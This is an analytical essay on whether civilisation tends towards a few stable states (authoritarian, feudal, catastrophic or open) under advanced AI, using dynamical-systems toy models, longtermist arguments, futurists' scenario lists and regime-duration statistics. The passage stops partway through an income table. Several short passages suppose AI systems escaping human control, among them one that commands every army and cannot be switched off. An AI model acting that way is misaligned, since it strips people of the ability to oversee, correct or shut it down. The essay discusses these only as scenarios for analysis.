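# The stable states of civilisation under transformative technology: authoritarian, feudal, catastrophic or open

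## What does it mean to say that a civilisation has attractors?

Some writers on the long-run future say that civilisation has attractors. They mean that human societies can settle into only a few basic arrangements, and that powerful new technology, especially advanced AI, will push the world out of its present arrangement and into one of them. The candidates are an authoritarian order, in which one centre commands the means of force and its subjects cannot remove it; a feudal order, in which several private owners of productive assets and force rule over people who have no independent means; a catastrophe, which may mean human extinction, the loss of control to AI systems or the collapse of large-scale social organisation; and an open, participatory order, in which many people share power, can replace their rulers and have an effective say in decisions. Most of these are bad, and they worry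 that whichever one arrives will keep itself in place.

### The vocabulary

In the theory of dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies things that change over time according to a rule, an *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves towards from nearby starting points and returns to after small disturbances. A *state* is a complete description of the system at one moment, which for a pendulum means its angle and its speed. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting points from which the system ends up there. A pendulum swinging in air has one attractor, hanging motionless, and almost every starting position lies in its basin. Nobody could write down the complete state of a civilisation, so applying the idea to one means picking a few features, such as who holds power or how many people are alive, and assuming that the rest matters little.

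A *shock* is a sudden change of state that comes from outside the rule, such as a plague, a coup or an invasion. A *threshold* is the boundary between two basins. If a shock pushes the system across a threshold, the system moves towards a different attractor and keeps doing so after the shock ends. Otherwise it drifts back, and in time little trace of the shock remains.

In the encyclopedia article *Attractor*, Milnor (2006) cautions that the mathematical term implies no attractive force and only describes where typical paths go in the long run. A tyranny could therefore be an attractor even if nobody wanted one and no single cause drew societies towards it.

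*Path-dependence* is the dependence of later outcomes on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. A system with two basins is path-dependent because an accident near the threshold can decide which basin it enters. *Lock-in* means that some feature of the world is very likely to persist for a very long time. *Transformative technology* is technology that changes society as deeply as agriculture or industry did, and the main candidate today is advanced AI. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people do.

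### A model with one variable

A toy model makes these terms concrete. Let x be the share of power that the general population holds, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it), and suppose that x changes over time according to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − a)

where a is some fixed number between 0 and 1. The left side is the speed at which x changes. It is zero at exactly three places, x = 0, x = a and x = 1, so a society at any of these points stays there if nothing disturbs it. Everywhere else the factors x and (1 − x) are positive, and the sign of the whole depends on (x − a). Above a, the population's share grows until it approaches 1. Below a, it shrinks towards 0. One can read this as a story about bargaining strength: people who already hold enough power can use it to gain more, and people who hold too little lose what they have.

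The two ends are therefore stable and the middle point is not. The slope of the right-hand side at each resting point shows how stable that point is. It is −a at 0, −(1 − a) at 1, and a(1 − a) at the middle point. A small deviation dies away where the slope is negative and grows where it is positive. So every society that starts above the threshold a ends up open, and every society that starts below it ends up closed.

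With a = 0.3, the open basin runs from 0.3 to 1 and covers 70% of the range. With a = 0.8, it covers only 20%. A society at x = 0.6 is inside the open basin when a = 0.3, and its population gains power at a rate of 0.072 per unit of time. When a = 0.8, the same society is outside the basin, and its population loses power at a rate of 0.048. A technology can therefore change the outcome by moving a, without directly changing the society's distribution of power. Cheap mass surveillance might do this if it meant that a population needed a larger share of power than before to defend the share it had.

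*Resilience in Complex Systems* (2021), an introductory essay, gives examples of both routes. A disruptive product pushes a market across the critical point between the old attractor and a new one, and the market's own dynamics work against the change until it crosses that point. Techniques for removing carbon dioxide from the air would shift the critical point itself, by raising the concentration that humanity could still reverse. The essay warns that people may respond to the higher limit by emitting more, and so use up the benefit. This warning applies to politics as well.

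Raising a does not by itself topple an open society, so a society can stay calm for a long time while the loss it could survive shrinks. At a = 0.8, a society resting at x = 1 stays there, but it can now survive only losses of power smaller than 0.2, when before it could survive any loss smaller than 0.7. It also recovers more slowly from small losses, at a rate of 0.2 instead of 0.7. The open state stops being stable only when a reaches 1, and then even the smallest loss eventually takes the society to x = 0.

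Undoing the technology also may not undo the result. Suppose a rises to 0.8, the society at 0.6 slides to 0.1, and a reform then brings a back to 0.3. The society is still below the threshold, so it keeps falling. The same reform would have worked if it had come while x was still at 0.5.

The percentages are less reliable than the overall shape. Nobody has measured a for any real society, and "70% of the range" means a 70% chance of ending up open only if every starting point is equally likely, which there is no reason to assume. The figure also depends on the choice of scale. If the population's power were measured by the square of x, the same open basin at a = 0.3 would cover 91% of the range. A change of scale doesn't alter the order of points along the line. There are still two stable ends with a threshold between them, and the present position stays on the same side of that threshold.

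### Four claims that are easy to run together

A person who calls authoritarian rule an attractor may mean that it is stable, that it is easy to enter, that it is hard to leave, or that it is where we are heading. In the model these have different answers, here for the open state:

| Claim about the open state | What decides it in the model | a = 0.3 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is stable | Whether small deviations die away | Yes | Yes |
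| It is easy to enter | Share of starting points that lead to it | 70% | 20% |
| It is hard to leave | Size of the shock needed to dislodge it | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| It is where we are heading | Which side of a we are on | Only if x is above 0.3 | Only if x is above 0.8 |

Stability is the weakest of the four. Both ends are stable at both values of a, so we can't infer how likely tyranny is from an argument that it would be stable, and the same argument may well apply to democracy. In mathematics, a point can be stable without attracting anything, and the reverse is also possible. *On the Concept of Attractor* (Milnor, 1985) describes a flow on a plane that leaves every point of certain concentric circles where it is and pushes everything between them slightly outwards. These circles get ever smaller around a central point. The centre is stable because anything that starts near it is confined by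 the circles and stays near it, but nothing ever moves towards it. The paper also gives the reverse case, a point on a ring that every path travels towards, always in the same direction. The point is not stable, even though every path ends up there, because a nudge just past it sends the path all the way round again.

The rows on entering and leaving have the same numbers only because there is one variable, so the distance from the open end to the threshold is also the width of the open basin. In real cases, how easily a system enters a state and how easily it leaves are separate matters. The 2021 essay describes a model island of rabbits and foxes where the populations settle into a steady balance from any start at which both species are present. An island with only three foxes still moves to that balance, but if someone removes every fox, none are left to breed and foxes never return on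 their own. The system cannot leave the foxless state without outside help, and almost no starting points lead into it. Mathematicians call a state that a system never leaves an *absorbing state*. The essay counts the foxless island as an attractor with its own basin, but it is not one under Milnor's definition, which requires an attractor to draw in more than a vanishing share of starting points.

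Where we are heading depends on our present position and on how the threshold moves, and so partly on timing. With the threshold a at 0.3, a society at x = 0.6 takes about 2.5 units of model time to climb to 0.8. If an invention raises a to 0.8 before then, the society starts to fall; if the invention comes later, the society is already safe. Two people could agree on every stable state and basin but still disagree about the outcome, because they disagree about which change comes first. If random shocks keep arriving, which state the system spends most of its time in is a separate question.

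### What longtermists mean by "attractor state"

Much of the discussion of attractors in civilisation's future comes from longtermism, the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. An obvious objection to longtermism is that the effects of anything we do now fade or become unpredictable within a few generations. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, and they introduce attractor states to answer it.

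The definition starts from the set of all possible states of the world at an instant, each specified in full detail. History is a path through this set. An attractor state is any part of the set where the world, once it enters, tends to stay for an extremely long time. Suppose there are at least two attractor states that differ greatly in value, and the world is in neither but may soon settle into one. If an action available today changes the odds between them, its effect will not fade, because attractor states are persistent by definition.

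This notion requires less than the mathematical one. It has no basin, because the definition covers what happens after a civilisation enters a state but not whether nearby states lead there. Greaves and MacAskill call human extinction "an attractor state par excellence", and it fits their definition because the chance that humanity would evolve a second time is tiny. Whether extinction is an attractor in the mathematical sense depends on whether a few thousand survivors would tend to dwindle or recover. If they would recover, extinction is not an attractor in that sense, just as the island without foxes is not.

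An attractor state in their sense can also be broad and allow much change. They count humanity's continued existence as one, though to a lesser extent than extinction, and it includes free societies, tyrannies and everything in between. MathWorld's reference entry *Attractor* defines an attractor as the smallest unit that does not split further into attractors with separate basins. "Humanity survives" does not meet this definition if there is more than one stable way to survive.

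Greaves and MacAskill's revised paper, *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), uses the term "persistent state" and requires that the *expected* time the world remains in such a state be extremely long. The new name is better because it doesn't suggest that the world is sliding towards these states. The argument requires only that the world might enter one of them and that we can affect the odds. Besides extinction, their main examples are futures controlled by an artificial superintelligence, by which they mean artificial systems that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition leaves open whether technology could make such control last, which is an empirical question.

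The test of duration can be hard to apply even in familiar cases. The earlier version of the paper lists severe climate change among the possible attractor states, but says in a footnote that this is unclear. Climate change qualifies if a warmer planet is permanently worse to live on, but not if the harm comes mainly from a limited period of adaptation.

A claim about attractors also needs to specify what persists. A contributor to the online discussion *Surely “lock-in” implies stability and persistence?* points out that the existence of a large interstellar civilisation might be an attractor state while healthy norms and institutions within it are not. Such a civilisation could last for ages while moving unpredictably between good and bad conditions, and its average value over that time might be close to zero. Similarly, "authoritarian rule persists" might mean that one regime persists,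 or that regimes come and go but are all authoritarian, and an argument for one meaning may not support the other.

Longtermists disagree about how many such states there are and how much they differ in value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* examines an assumption it calls Dichotomy, that the future is almost certain to have either close to zero value or some specific very high value. The essay treats this assumption as the main defence of prioritising existential risk reduction. If there are several persistent futures of middling value, such as a comfortable oligarchy, then avoiding catastrophe still leaves much undecided about how good the future will be.

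### What one variable leaves out

The line from 0 to 1 cannot represent all four outcomes. Authoritarian and feudal orders both sit near x = 0, since the general population has almost no power in either, and they differ in how many others hold it. Extinction is not on the line. A model of all four outcomes needs at least two more variables, one for how concentrated power is among the powerful and one for whether a society still exists. With more variables, a threshold is a surface rather than a point, and a change that looks safe on one variable can cross the threshold through its effect on another. *Near critical interior dynamics in a model of state society interaction* (2026) goes one step beyond the single line by modelling state and society as separate, competing quantities, and it mentions settings in which the parameters of their interaction change over time.

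The toy model leaves out that last possibility, which is a serious gap. It treats a as a constant that only an outside event can change, but in reality the people who hold power help set it. A ruling group that gains power can change the electoral law or buy surveillance equipment, and each step raises the threshold for everyone else. The rule that governs the system then depends on the system's past states.

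Historical data suggest the same. In *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026) took yearly measurements of the political institutions of the world's countries from 1900 to 2021. They reduced each country's measurements for each year to two numbers, one running from autocracy to democracy and the other capturing a trade-off between electoral capability and civil liberties, so that each country traces a path across a two-dimensional map. The researchers measured how long countries stayed within a small circle around their starting position, and averaged the results by region of the map in thirty-year windows. Between 1900 and 1930, countries tended to stay for long periods in two regions, a democratic one that lasted throughout the study period and a middle one that included colonies and monarchies such as Hungary and Japan. The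 middle region dissolved by mid-century. A region at the autocratic extreme took its place, was most stable between 1960 and 1990, and has weakened since.

Someone listing stable regimes in 1910 would reasonably have included hereditary monarchy. This gives supporters of the open society some encouragement, but less than it may seem. The method measures how long countries stay put, which longtermists call persistence. It does not show that countries return after a disturbance. The averages also leave out any stretch in which a country was still inside its circle when the observed period ended, so they probably understate how long the most stable countries stay put. All the data come from a century in which every government needed human soldiers and officials.

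The equation also ignores the fact that people read forecasts and react to them. If enough people believe that the public's share of power is nearing the threshold, they may organise and push it back up, which would prove the forecast wrong. They may also conclude that the other side is going to win and give in early, which would make the forecast come true. We can't work out which is more likely from the mathematics of basins.

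Reacting promptly does not always stabilise a system either. McCaul (2026), in *The Phases of Hierarchy*, models a population that periodically compares a policy's results with what it expected, then votes by majority on which way to move the policy. A larger electorate detects small errors more reliably and so reacts to them more strongly, with the strength of the reaction growing roughly as the square root of the number of voters. Beyond a critical strength, each vote overshoots in the opposite direction from the last, and policy swings back and forth permanently. In one example, a disturbance dies away with 51 voters but becomes a permanent oscillation with 249. Longer intervals between votes restore stability. McCaul's voters react only to the last result, without anticipating the next, and in the main version of the model they judge independently of one another, which real voters rarely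 do. The numbers therefore can't be applied to actual democracies, but the model does show that a well-informed, responsive public can keep a system from settling.

### Cycles and drift

Talk of a few end states assumes that civilisation will settle into one, but it may cycle instead. In mathematics, a closed loop can be an attractor, so that after a disturbance the system returns to a repeating sequence of states rather than to a single one. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover, under ten scenarios that differ in resources and form of government. In the simulation, civilisations under rule by one may preserve more technical capacity through a collapse and recover faster, but they are more prone to repeated collapse when resources are scarce or outside hazards are high. Those under rule by a few may fall further and recover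 more slowly. These differences are largely assumptions built into the model, with some support from the literature on past societies, so the simulation is not evidence for them. It does show that tyranny and collapse could be two phases of the same cycle.

The other alternative is endless drift, which is surprisingly hard to rule out. Besides mapping regions of stability, Uhlig and colleagues tried to reproduce the movements of 108 countries between 1990 and 2020 with a random walk. Each simulated country alternates between waits of random length and jumps of random size, both drawn to follow the patterns in the historical record. According to the paper, nothing in this procedure draws a country towards any particular kind of regime. It still matched both the average distance that countries travelled and the wide variation between those that moved a lot and those that barely moved. The waits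 in the historical record vary so much that their average appears to have no finite value, and in that case some countries will stay put for decades by chance alone. The match concerns how far countries moved and is little guide to where they ended up, so it does not refute the existence of basins. But it does make a long spell of democracy or dictatorship weak evidence that anything is holding the regime in place.

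Even a civilisation that drifts could have an attractor. Under Milnor's 1985 definition, every system in a very large class has at least one, and for some systems it is the entire space of possible states. The claim that civilisation has attractors is therefore informative only if the attractors are few and small, and if it matters which one we reach.

Even then it might not help anyone to choose. Tarsney, in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, raises the possibility that human societies are chaotic in the respects that determine our actions' long-term effects, so that tiny differences now produce very large ones later. We could not then steer the far future predictably, because we can't measure the present exactly. A chaotic system can still have definite end states. Milnor reports an example by the mathematician Ittai Kan with two attractors whose basins are so finely mixed that every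 region of starting points, however small, contains some that lead to one and some to the other. A civilisation like that would almost certainly end up in one of two known conditions, but we couldn't tell which by measuring the present, however precisely.

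## Who expects tyranny, feudalism or collapse, and why those three?

The most explicit list of attractors, or stable states, for civilisation comes from Jim Rutt, an American businessman who later chaired the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. He thought that civilisation might soon leave its present stable state and could fall into any of four bad ones. Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes and speaks about global risks, names two. Decades earlier, futures researchers had drawn up lists with many of the same entries, mostly without describing them as attractors. How much this agreement proves depends on how each of them made their list.

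### Rutt's five basins

*In Search of the 5th Attractor* (Rutt, 2017) is the written version of a talk Rutt gave in October 2014. He starts by distinguishing "progression" from progress, since societies move from one condition to another without necessarily improving. He thinks a complex system should be able to surprise an observer at least sometimes. His example is a star that shines quietly for billions of years and then explodes, releasing more energy in a few months than in its whole life before.

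The example of the exploding star supports the idea that an order can end suddenly after a long calm, but it doesn't help us predict what comes next. Astronomers can tell in advance which stars will explode, mainly from their mass, because they know the physics, and nobody has comparable knowledge of societies.

In an obituary of Rutt, who died in May 2026, the writer Jonathan Rowson lists Rutt's four bad basins for what comes next: neofeudalism, neofascism, religious fundamentalism and collapse. The collapse could be environmental or "endogenous", which Rowson takes to mean financial. *Building a Fifth Attractor Before Civilizational Collapse Occurs*, an AI-assisted summary of Rutt's argument, describes neo-fascism as authoritarian nationalism joined to state capitalism, with China and Russia as examples, and the religious basin as a "neo-Dark Ages" of theocratic rule under any of several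 faiths. In the summary, neo-feudalism grows out of radical libertarianism once the owners of capital use AI to make their advantage permanent, and collapse is a chain of infrastructure failures. These details are AI-paraphrased and deserve less trust than the four names, which broadly match Rowson's.

The same summary compares a society to a marble in a bowl. If a large enough shock throws the marble out, it must land in another bowl. Movements with money, followers and institutions are already building the four bad bowls, so on this view people urgently need to build a fifth before the next big shock. Future Thinkers, a podcast that interviewed Rutt, describes the fifth bowl, or attractor, as a new social operating system that respects ecological limits and suits human nature. Rutt and his friends called the wider project Game B.

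In mathematics, a basin follows from the rule that governs the system, whereas Rutt's basins are things that people construct, which makes them more like governments in waiting. This is sensible as a point about politics. When a broad coalition brought down the Shah of Iran in 1979, the clerics had a network of mosques and a leader, and they ended up with the state. But an organised movement that is well placed to take power may still be unable to keep it.

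If movements create the stable states, then a list of those states covers only the movements that someone could see when it was written. The idea of stable states doesn't itself imply that there are four. A society also doesn't have to settle into any of them. China spent most of the years between 1911 and 1949 under rival warlords, foreign occupation and civil war, and an observer could reasonably have said throughout that the old order had gone and no new one had replaced it.

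### Schmachtenberger's two failures

Schmachtenberger comes closer to deriving his categories. In Neurohacker Collective's podcast *Homegrown Humans*, in the summer of 2022, he speaks of "catastrophes and dystopias as the two things we have to simultaneously prevent", and of finding a third attractor that is neither. The two failures lie at opposite ends of one variable, how far control is centralised. When there is too little control, each rival builds the dangerous weapon or burns the fuel because the others do. This is a *multipolar trap*, a competition in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. A power strong enough to stop such races is also one that nobody can check, so preventing catastrophe this way risks dystopia.

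The programme note for The Consilience Project's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1*, a recorded conversation with him, words the contrast more neatly, as "chaotic breakdown" against "oppressive authoritarian control". The note calls these "two of the most likely outcomes". That is a stronger claim than the one he defends in the 2022 conversation, where each failure follows *if* the world takes a certain course. Showing that they are "most likely" would also require knowing how probable each course is.

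He gives his reasons for expecting breakdown in another conversation, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*. He argues that power stays roughly balanced among animals. Mutations turn up at similar rates in lions and gazelles, so when lions get faster, the slow gazelles die and the next generation of gazelles is faster too. The strongest lion is perhaps twice as strong as the typical one. Toolmaking breaks this balance, because a person who understands why a sharp stone cuts can design a sharper one without waiting for a mutation. Human hunters could therefore improve faster than their prey could adapt. A head of state now has perhaps billions of times the killing capacity of an ordinary citizen.

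To this he adds rivalry, meaning any contest in which a group can get ahead at the expense of outsiders or shared resources. When someone invents a tool that gives them an edge, their rivals copy and improve it, and everyone's power keeps growing. If using that power always does some harm, the harm grows exponentially until a planet of fixed size can't absorb it. He thinks nobody can stop the technology, so rivalry must end. He describes a hard fork in which either people build a civilisation without rivalrous contests, which would mean changing things as basic as nation states and private balance sheets, or the human experiment as we know it ends.

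Rutt, playing the sceptic, suggested a milder approach of keeping liberal democracy, getting money out of politics, charging polluters the full cost of the damage they do, and managing shared resources along the lines that the political economist Elinor Ostrom described. Schmachtenberger answered that this could not work even in principle.

That answer claims too much. Suppose that rivals' activity grows by a factor g each decade, and that the harm from each unit of activity changes by a factor h. If the harm in the starting decade is H, the harm n decades later is

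H(gh)ⁿ

and the total over all time is finite whenever gh is less than 1. If activity doubles every decade and the harm per unit falls by 60%, then gh is 0.8 and the total never exceeds five times H. If the harm per unit falls by only 40%, gh is 1.2, every decade is 20% worse than the last, and the total grows without limit. Whether rivalry combined with growing technology destroys itself is therefore a question about the size of gh, and one has to go and measure it.

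Schmachtenberger's reply is the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption, because the lower cost opens up new uses. In the formula, lowering h raises g. Civilization Research Institute's *Reality Check* (2025) provides the sort of evidence he would need. It reviews decades of campaigns and treaties and finds that global totals for fertiliser, plastics and fossil fuels, among others, kept rising anyway. It counts 10 ocean dead zones in 1960 and more than 500 now. It concludes that there is no historical precedent for a strategy that could prevent the "catastrophic risks and control dystopias" ahead, a pairing very close to Schmachtenberger's.

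The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. A rising total does not show that a campaign had no effect, since the total might have risen faster without it. The Civilization Research Institute also mentions the campaigns to ban leaded petrol and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and both campaigns succeeded. The last country to sell leaded petrol for ordinary cars stopped in 2021, and CFC production has almost ceased. The institute compares today's nuclear arsenal with the one at the beginning of the Cold War, which omits the fall from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now.

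Schmachtenberger draws a better argument from the same case of lead. Regulators acted only after lead had damaged people's brains for decades, and with AI or engineered pathogens there may not be that much time to respond. In terms of the formula, if the harm in an early decade is enough to kill everyone, it doesn't matter that the total would eventually have levelled off. The argument holds even if most environmental campaigns worked well. It is a good reason to take catastrophe seriously, though it gives no probability for it.

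His scheme leaves out feudalism. A world in which several owners of land, machines and private armies rule over everyone else would be a dystopia, but too much central control would not be the cause. Adding a feudal attractor to his two requires another mechanism, and the one usually proposed is automation that leaves most people with no labour that anyone needs.

Rutt and Schmachtenberger also shouldn't be counted as two independent witnesses, because friends who have talked for years tend to produce similar lists. Rutt told the podcast Denizen that around 2008 he talked for three or four hours with Jordan Hall, then a new trustee at the Santa Fe Institute, and that the two found they saw things in much the same way. Further talks led to a 64-page paper that people in the Game B movement call the "Rutt Doc". On his own show, Rutt treats Hall, Schmachtenberger and himself as members of one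 circle with a shared jargon.

### Two older lists

Jim Dator, a futures researcher at the University of Hawaii, was not part of that circle. He collected images of the future that people in many cultures already held, and found that they fit into four groups. In *continued growth* the economy keeps growing, and in *collapse* society falls to a much lower level of organisation. In *discipline* people organise their lives around an overriding value, which might be ecological, religious or political, and accept limits for its sake. In *transformation* technology or a change of spirit turns human life into something quite different. Dator explained the scheme in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (2009), and insisted that none of the four is good or bad in itself, since some people would welcome even the collapse of the present economy.

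The Global Scenario Group, an international team that the Tellus Institute and the Stockholm Environment Institute convened in 1995, was less neutral. It described three classes of future, each with two variants. In *Conventional Worlds*, the present system continues, either through market forces or with strong policy reform. In *Great Transitions*, society changes deeply for the better, towards local self-sufficiency or towards a more just and sustainable global society. In *Barbarization*, society changes deeply for the worse. Either crises run out of control and institutions collapse (*Breakdown*), or the powerful respond to the threat of breakdown with force and withdraw into protected enclaves, leaving an impoverished majority outside (*Fortress World*).

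| Outcome | Rutt | Schmachtenberger | Dator | Global Scenario Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule by one centre | Neo-fascism, religious fundamentalism | Dystopia | Discipline, in its harsher forms | Fortress World |
| Rule by several owners | Neo-feudalism | No separate entry | No separate entry | Fortress World |
| Catastrophe | Collapse | Catastrophe | Collapse | Breakdown |
| Open order | Fifth attractor | Third attractor | No clear match | Great Transitions |
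| Present order continues | No entry | No entry | Continued growth | Conventional Worlds |

Every column includes collapse, and nearly every column includes some form of tyranny, but only Rutt's lists feudalism separately. The larger disagreement is in the bottom row, where Rutt and Schmachtenberger have no entry for a future in which things carry on roughly as they are. Both have concluded that the present order will not last, so anyone who doubts that will find their lists incomplete.

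### Do the categories hold up?

None of these lists came from a model of how societies change. Dator found that the futures people imagine fall into four piles, so a future nobody had imagined could not be in any of them. The Global Scenario Group asked whether the world would change deeply and, if so, whether for better or worse. Every future fits somewhere under those two questions, but only because the categories include a judgement about whether the change is good. Believers in a strict religious commonwealth would call it a Great Transition, while its dissidents would call it barbarism. Schmachtenberger does have a mechanism, but it produces two bad outcomes rather than three.

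Classifying societies by how many people hold power gives exactly four outcomes: authoritarian rule (one), feudal rule (a few), an open order (many) and catastrophe (nobody, because no organised society is left). Aristotle used the first three numbers to classify constitutions in the *Politics*. If rule by many is the good case, the bad cases are tyranny, feudalism and collapse. This is probably much of the reason that different people's lists resemble one another. Anyone can produce the list this way without a theory of history, and would get the same list even if none of the four outcomes were stable. The resemblance is therefore poor evidence that tyranny, feudalism and collapse are attractors.

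Classifying regimes by the number of rulers also makes Rutt's religious basin redundant, since a theocracy is rule by one or by a few. But it leaves out why subjects obey, which matters for predicting how long a regime will last. Subjects who believe that God chose their ruler may obey for longer than subjects who are merely afraid.

Some futures fit more than one of the four categories. Suppose that an AI system takes command of every army and police force, that nobody can switch it off, and that it keeps everyone safe and well fed. This counts as a catastrophe, because humans have lost control to an AI system, and equally as an authoritarian order. Two forecasters could expect this same future, classify it differently, and publish very different odds for both tyranny and catastrophe. Anyone comparing such forecasts first needs to know how each forecaster classified AI rule.

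Tyranny and feudalism are also hard to separate. In a Fortress World, each enclave might have a different owner who rules the people inside it, while a joint command holds all the heavy weapons. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns worked somewhat like this for more than 250 years. About 260 lords governed their own domains, but the shogun made them spend alternate years in his capital and leave their families there as hostages. Whether this counts as rule by one or by a few depends on whether it is judged by military power or by landholding. The mix of the two kinds of rule helped keep the arrangement stable.

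A future that fits no category is easier to find, because we live in something like it. Suppose the world goes on with nearly 200 states, some democratic and some dictatorial, none able to command the rest. As a whole, this world is not authoritarian, because no single centre rules it, and it is not feudal, because the states are not private owners with dependants. It is not open either, because billions of people have no effective say in how they are governed, and it has not collapsed. It fits no category because the categories describe single societies, while the forecast concerns all of civilisation. Even if every dictatorship and every democracy were stable, the two could coexist permanently, and in the regime data of Uhlig and colleagues both kinds persist side by side for decades. To conclude that tyranny is an attractor for civilisation because it is one for a country, one needs a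 further argument that this mixture will end, for example because one state or company gains such a lead in AI that it can dictate to everybody else.

### The search for post-AGI equilibria

Some AI researchers have begun to treat the list of possible stable states as an open question. In July 2025 David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and several colleagues held a workshop in Vancouver called "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria: Are there any good ones?" The two main questions, both in the title, are which arrangements could last after AGI and whether any of them would be good for human beings. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spoke there on whether goodness can compete. Another workshop in the series followed in May 2026.

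In economics, an *equilibrium* is usually a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Unlike an attractor, it can be unstable, as the threshold point in the one-variable model is. The concept is useful because showing that a feudal order is an equilibrium requires saying who the parties are, what each of them wants and what each could do instead. One then has to check whether an owner would gain by arming a rival's dependants, or whether the owners would gain by merging under one ruler. If either is true, the feudal order isn't an equilibrium as described, even if many lists include it. This kind of analysis could also reveal an arrangement that nobody had thought to list.

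Duvenaud has remarked that there is no positive plan for the world after AGI. A good equilibrium could still exist without one. Nobody in 1700 had a plan for universal suffrage, and much of the world has it now. It took two centuries of trial and error, with several relapses, and enough people and institutions survived each relapse to try again. Schmachtenberger's argument about lead is a reason to doubt that the next transition will allow as many attempts.

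## How could one tell which stable state would dominate?

Tyranny would be the *dominant* state of civilisation if civilisation spent most of some stated period under it. That share of time depends on how often societies become tyrannies and how long they stay that way, so it is easy to calculate once both are known. Both are hard to estimate because the only regimes anyone has counted are those of separate countries, nearly all of them before advanced AI.

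### From rates to shares of time

The method has four steps:

1. Name the states, and define them so that a society is always in exactly one.
2. Estimate the chance per year of passing from each state to each of the others.
3. Calculate what share of its time the society would spend in each state if those rates stayed the same.
4. Vary the rates and see which of them change the answer.

The simplest case has two states, open and authoritarian. Let p be the yearly chance that an open society turns authoritarian, and q the yearly chance that an authoritarian one opens. In the long run, moves in one direction are as frequent as moves in the other, so the open share times p equals the authoritarian share times q. This gives

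open share = q / (p + q)

If p is 1% and q is 2%, the open share is 67%. The average stay in a state is one divided by the yearly chance of leaving it, so open periods last 100 years on average and authoritarian ones 50. If better surveillance cuts q to 0.05%, authoritarian periods last 2,000 years on average and the open share falls to about 5%. Open societies still fail at the same rate, so anyone who judged the danger by that rate would miss the change.

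The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, but how quickly the odds approach it depends on their size. At rates of 1% and 2% a year, the starting state's influence on the odds halves about every 23 years. If both rates were a hundred times smaller, the long-run share would still be 67%, but that influence would take about 2,300 years to halve. The odds over the next few centuries would then depend mostly on where the society began.

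Extinction complicates this, because nothing leaves it. Keep the rates at 1% and 0.05%, and suppose that an open society also has a 0.1% chance each year of going extinct, while an authoritarian one has none, perhaps because it keeps dangerous technology under guard. A civilisation that starts open can then expect 1,000 open years in all before extinction strikes. During those years it turns authoritarian ten times on average, for 2,000 years each time. Its expected survival is therefore 21,000 years, of which 20,000 are authoritarian. Yet extinction is certain in the end, and the odds at any given date look like this (rounded):

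| Years after an open start | Open | Authoritarian | Extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58% | 38% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 84% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 57% | 41% |
| 100,000 | under 1% | 1% | 99% |

An open order is the most likely state for roughly the first 70 years, an authoritarian one from then until about year 13,400, and extinction after that. Three forecasters with different time horizons could therefore each name a different dominant state and all be right.

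The fourth step is to assume that authoritarian societies face the same 0.1% risk of extinction. Expected survival then drops from 21,000 years to 1,000, of which about 870 are authoritarian. Most of the time is still spent under authoritarian rule, but the total depends on a tiny extinction rate that nobody has measured.

### Adding random shocks

One can also derive the rates from a model of how societies change. In the one-variable threshold model, x is the population's share of power and a is the threshold between the two basins. Small random shocks are assumed to keep arriving. They are as likely to raise x as to lower it, and their size does not depend on x. On rare occasions, several shocks in the same direction push the society across a, and it settles at the other end.

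Let σ measure the size of the shocks. If σ is small, the time spent near the open end, divided by the time spent near the closed end, is in the long run roughly

√(a / (1 − a)) × exp[(1 − 2a) / (6σ²)]

When σ is small, the exponential outweighs the square root. Its exponent is positive if a is below 0.5 and negative if a is above 0.5, so small shocks favour the open state only if a is below 0.5. With a = 0.45 and σ = 0.1, the society spends about five times as long open as closed. Halving σ to 0.05 raises the ratio to about 700.

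Economists call a state *stochastically stable* if the share of time the system spends there stays above zero as the shocks shrink towards zero. In 1993, Peyton Young and, separately, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob applied this idea to social conventions. In their models, people usually do what has worked before but occasionally make a mistake or experiment. When there are two conventions, the one that takes more simultaneous mistakes to overturn dominates in the long run.

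A political version of the model has ten army commanders who support whatever order is in place, except that each has a small chance of defecting each year. At least four must defect in the same year to bring down a tyranny, and at least six to bring down an open order. If the chance of defecting is 10%, a tyranny lasts 78 years on average and an open order about 6,800, so the country is open 99% of the time. If the chance is 1%, the open share rises to 99.99%, but the average tyranny lasts 500,000 years, so people who start out under one will get no benefit from the long-run average.

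The main limit on using stochastic stability is that its result is clearest when shocks are rare and small, which is also when a society takes longest to leave a bad state. In the threshold model with a = 0.45, halving the shocks makes the typical wait at the closed end roughly a thousand times longer, and new inventions will change a before that wait is over.

The result also depends on shocks being equally common in every state. If rulers can prevent shocks, their state can dominate without a large basin. A tyrant who watches his commanders closely might cut their chance of defecting to 1%, while in the open order it stays at 10%. It would still take four defections to bring down the tyranny and six to bring down the open order, but the country would now be a tyranny almost 99% of the time.

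### How long regimes have lasted

*Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) followed 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and classified each year of each country as democratic or dictatorial. A country counted as a democracy if voters elected its chief executive and legislature in elections that an opposition had some chance of winning. There were 49 transitions to democracy in 2,380 country-years of dictatorship, or 2.1% a year, and 39 transitions to dictatorship in 1,611 country-years of democracy, or 2.4% a year. If these rates held, about 46% of countries would be democratic in the long run.

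The rates behind that average vary enormously with income. The table gives them for each band of income per head (in 1985 US dollars, adjusted for differences in local prices), along with the long-run share implied by the formula above.

| Income per head | Dictatorships falling per year | Democracies falling per year | Implied long-run democratic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% | 5% |
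| $1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% | 30% |
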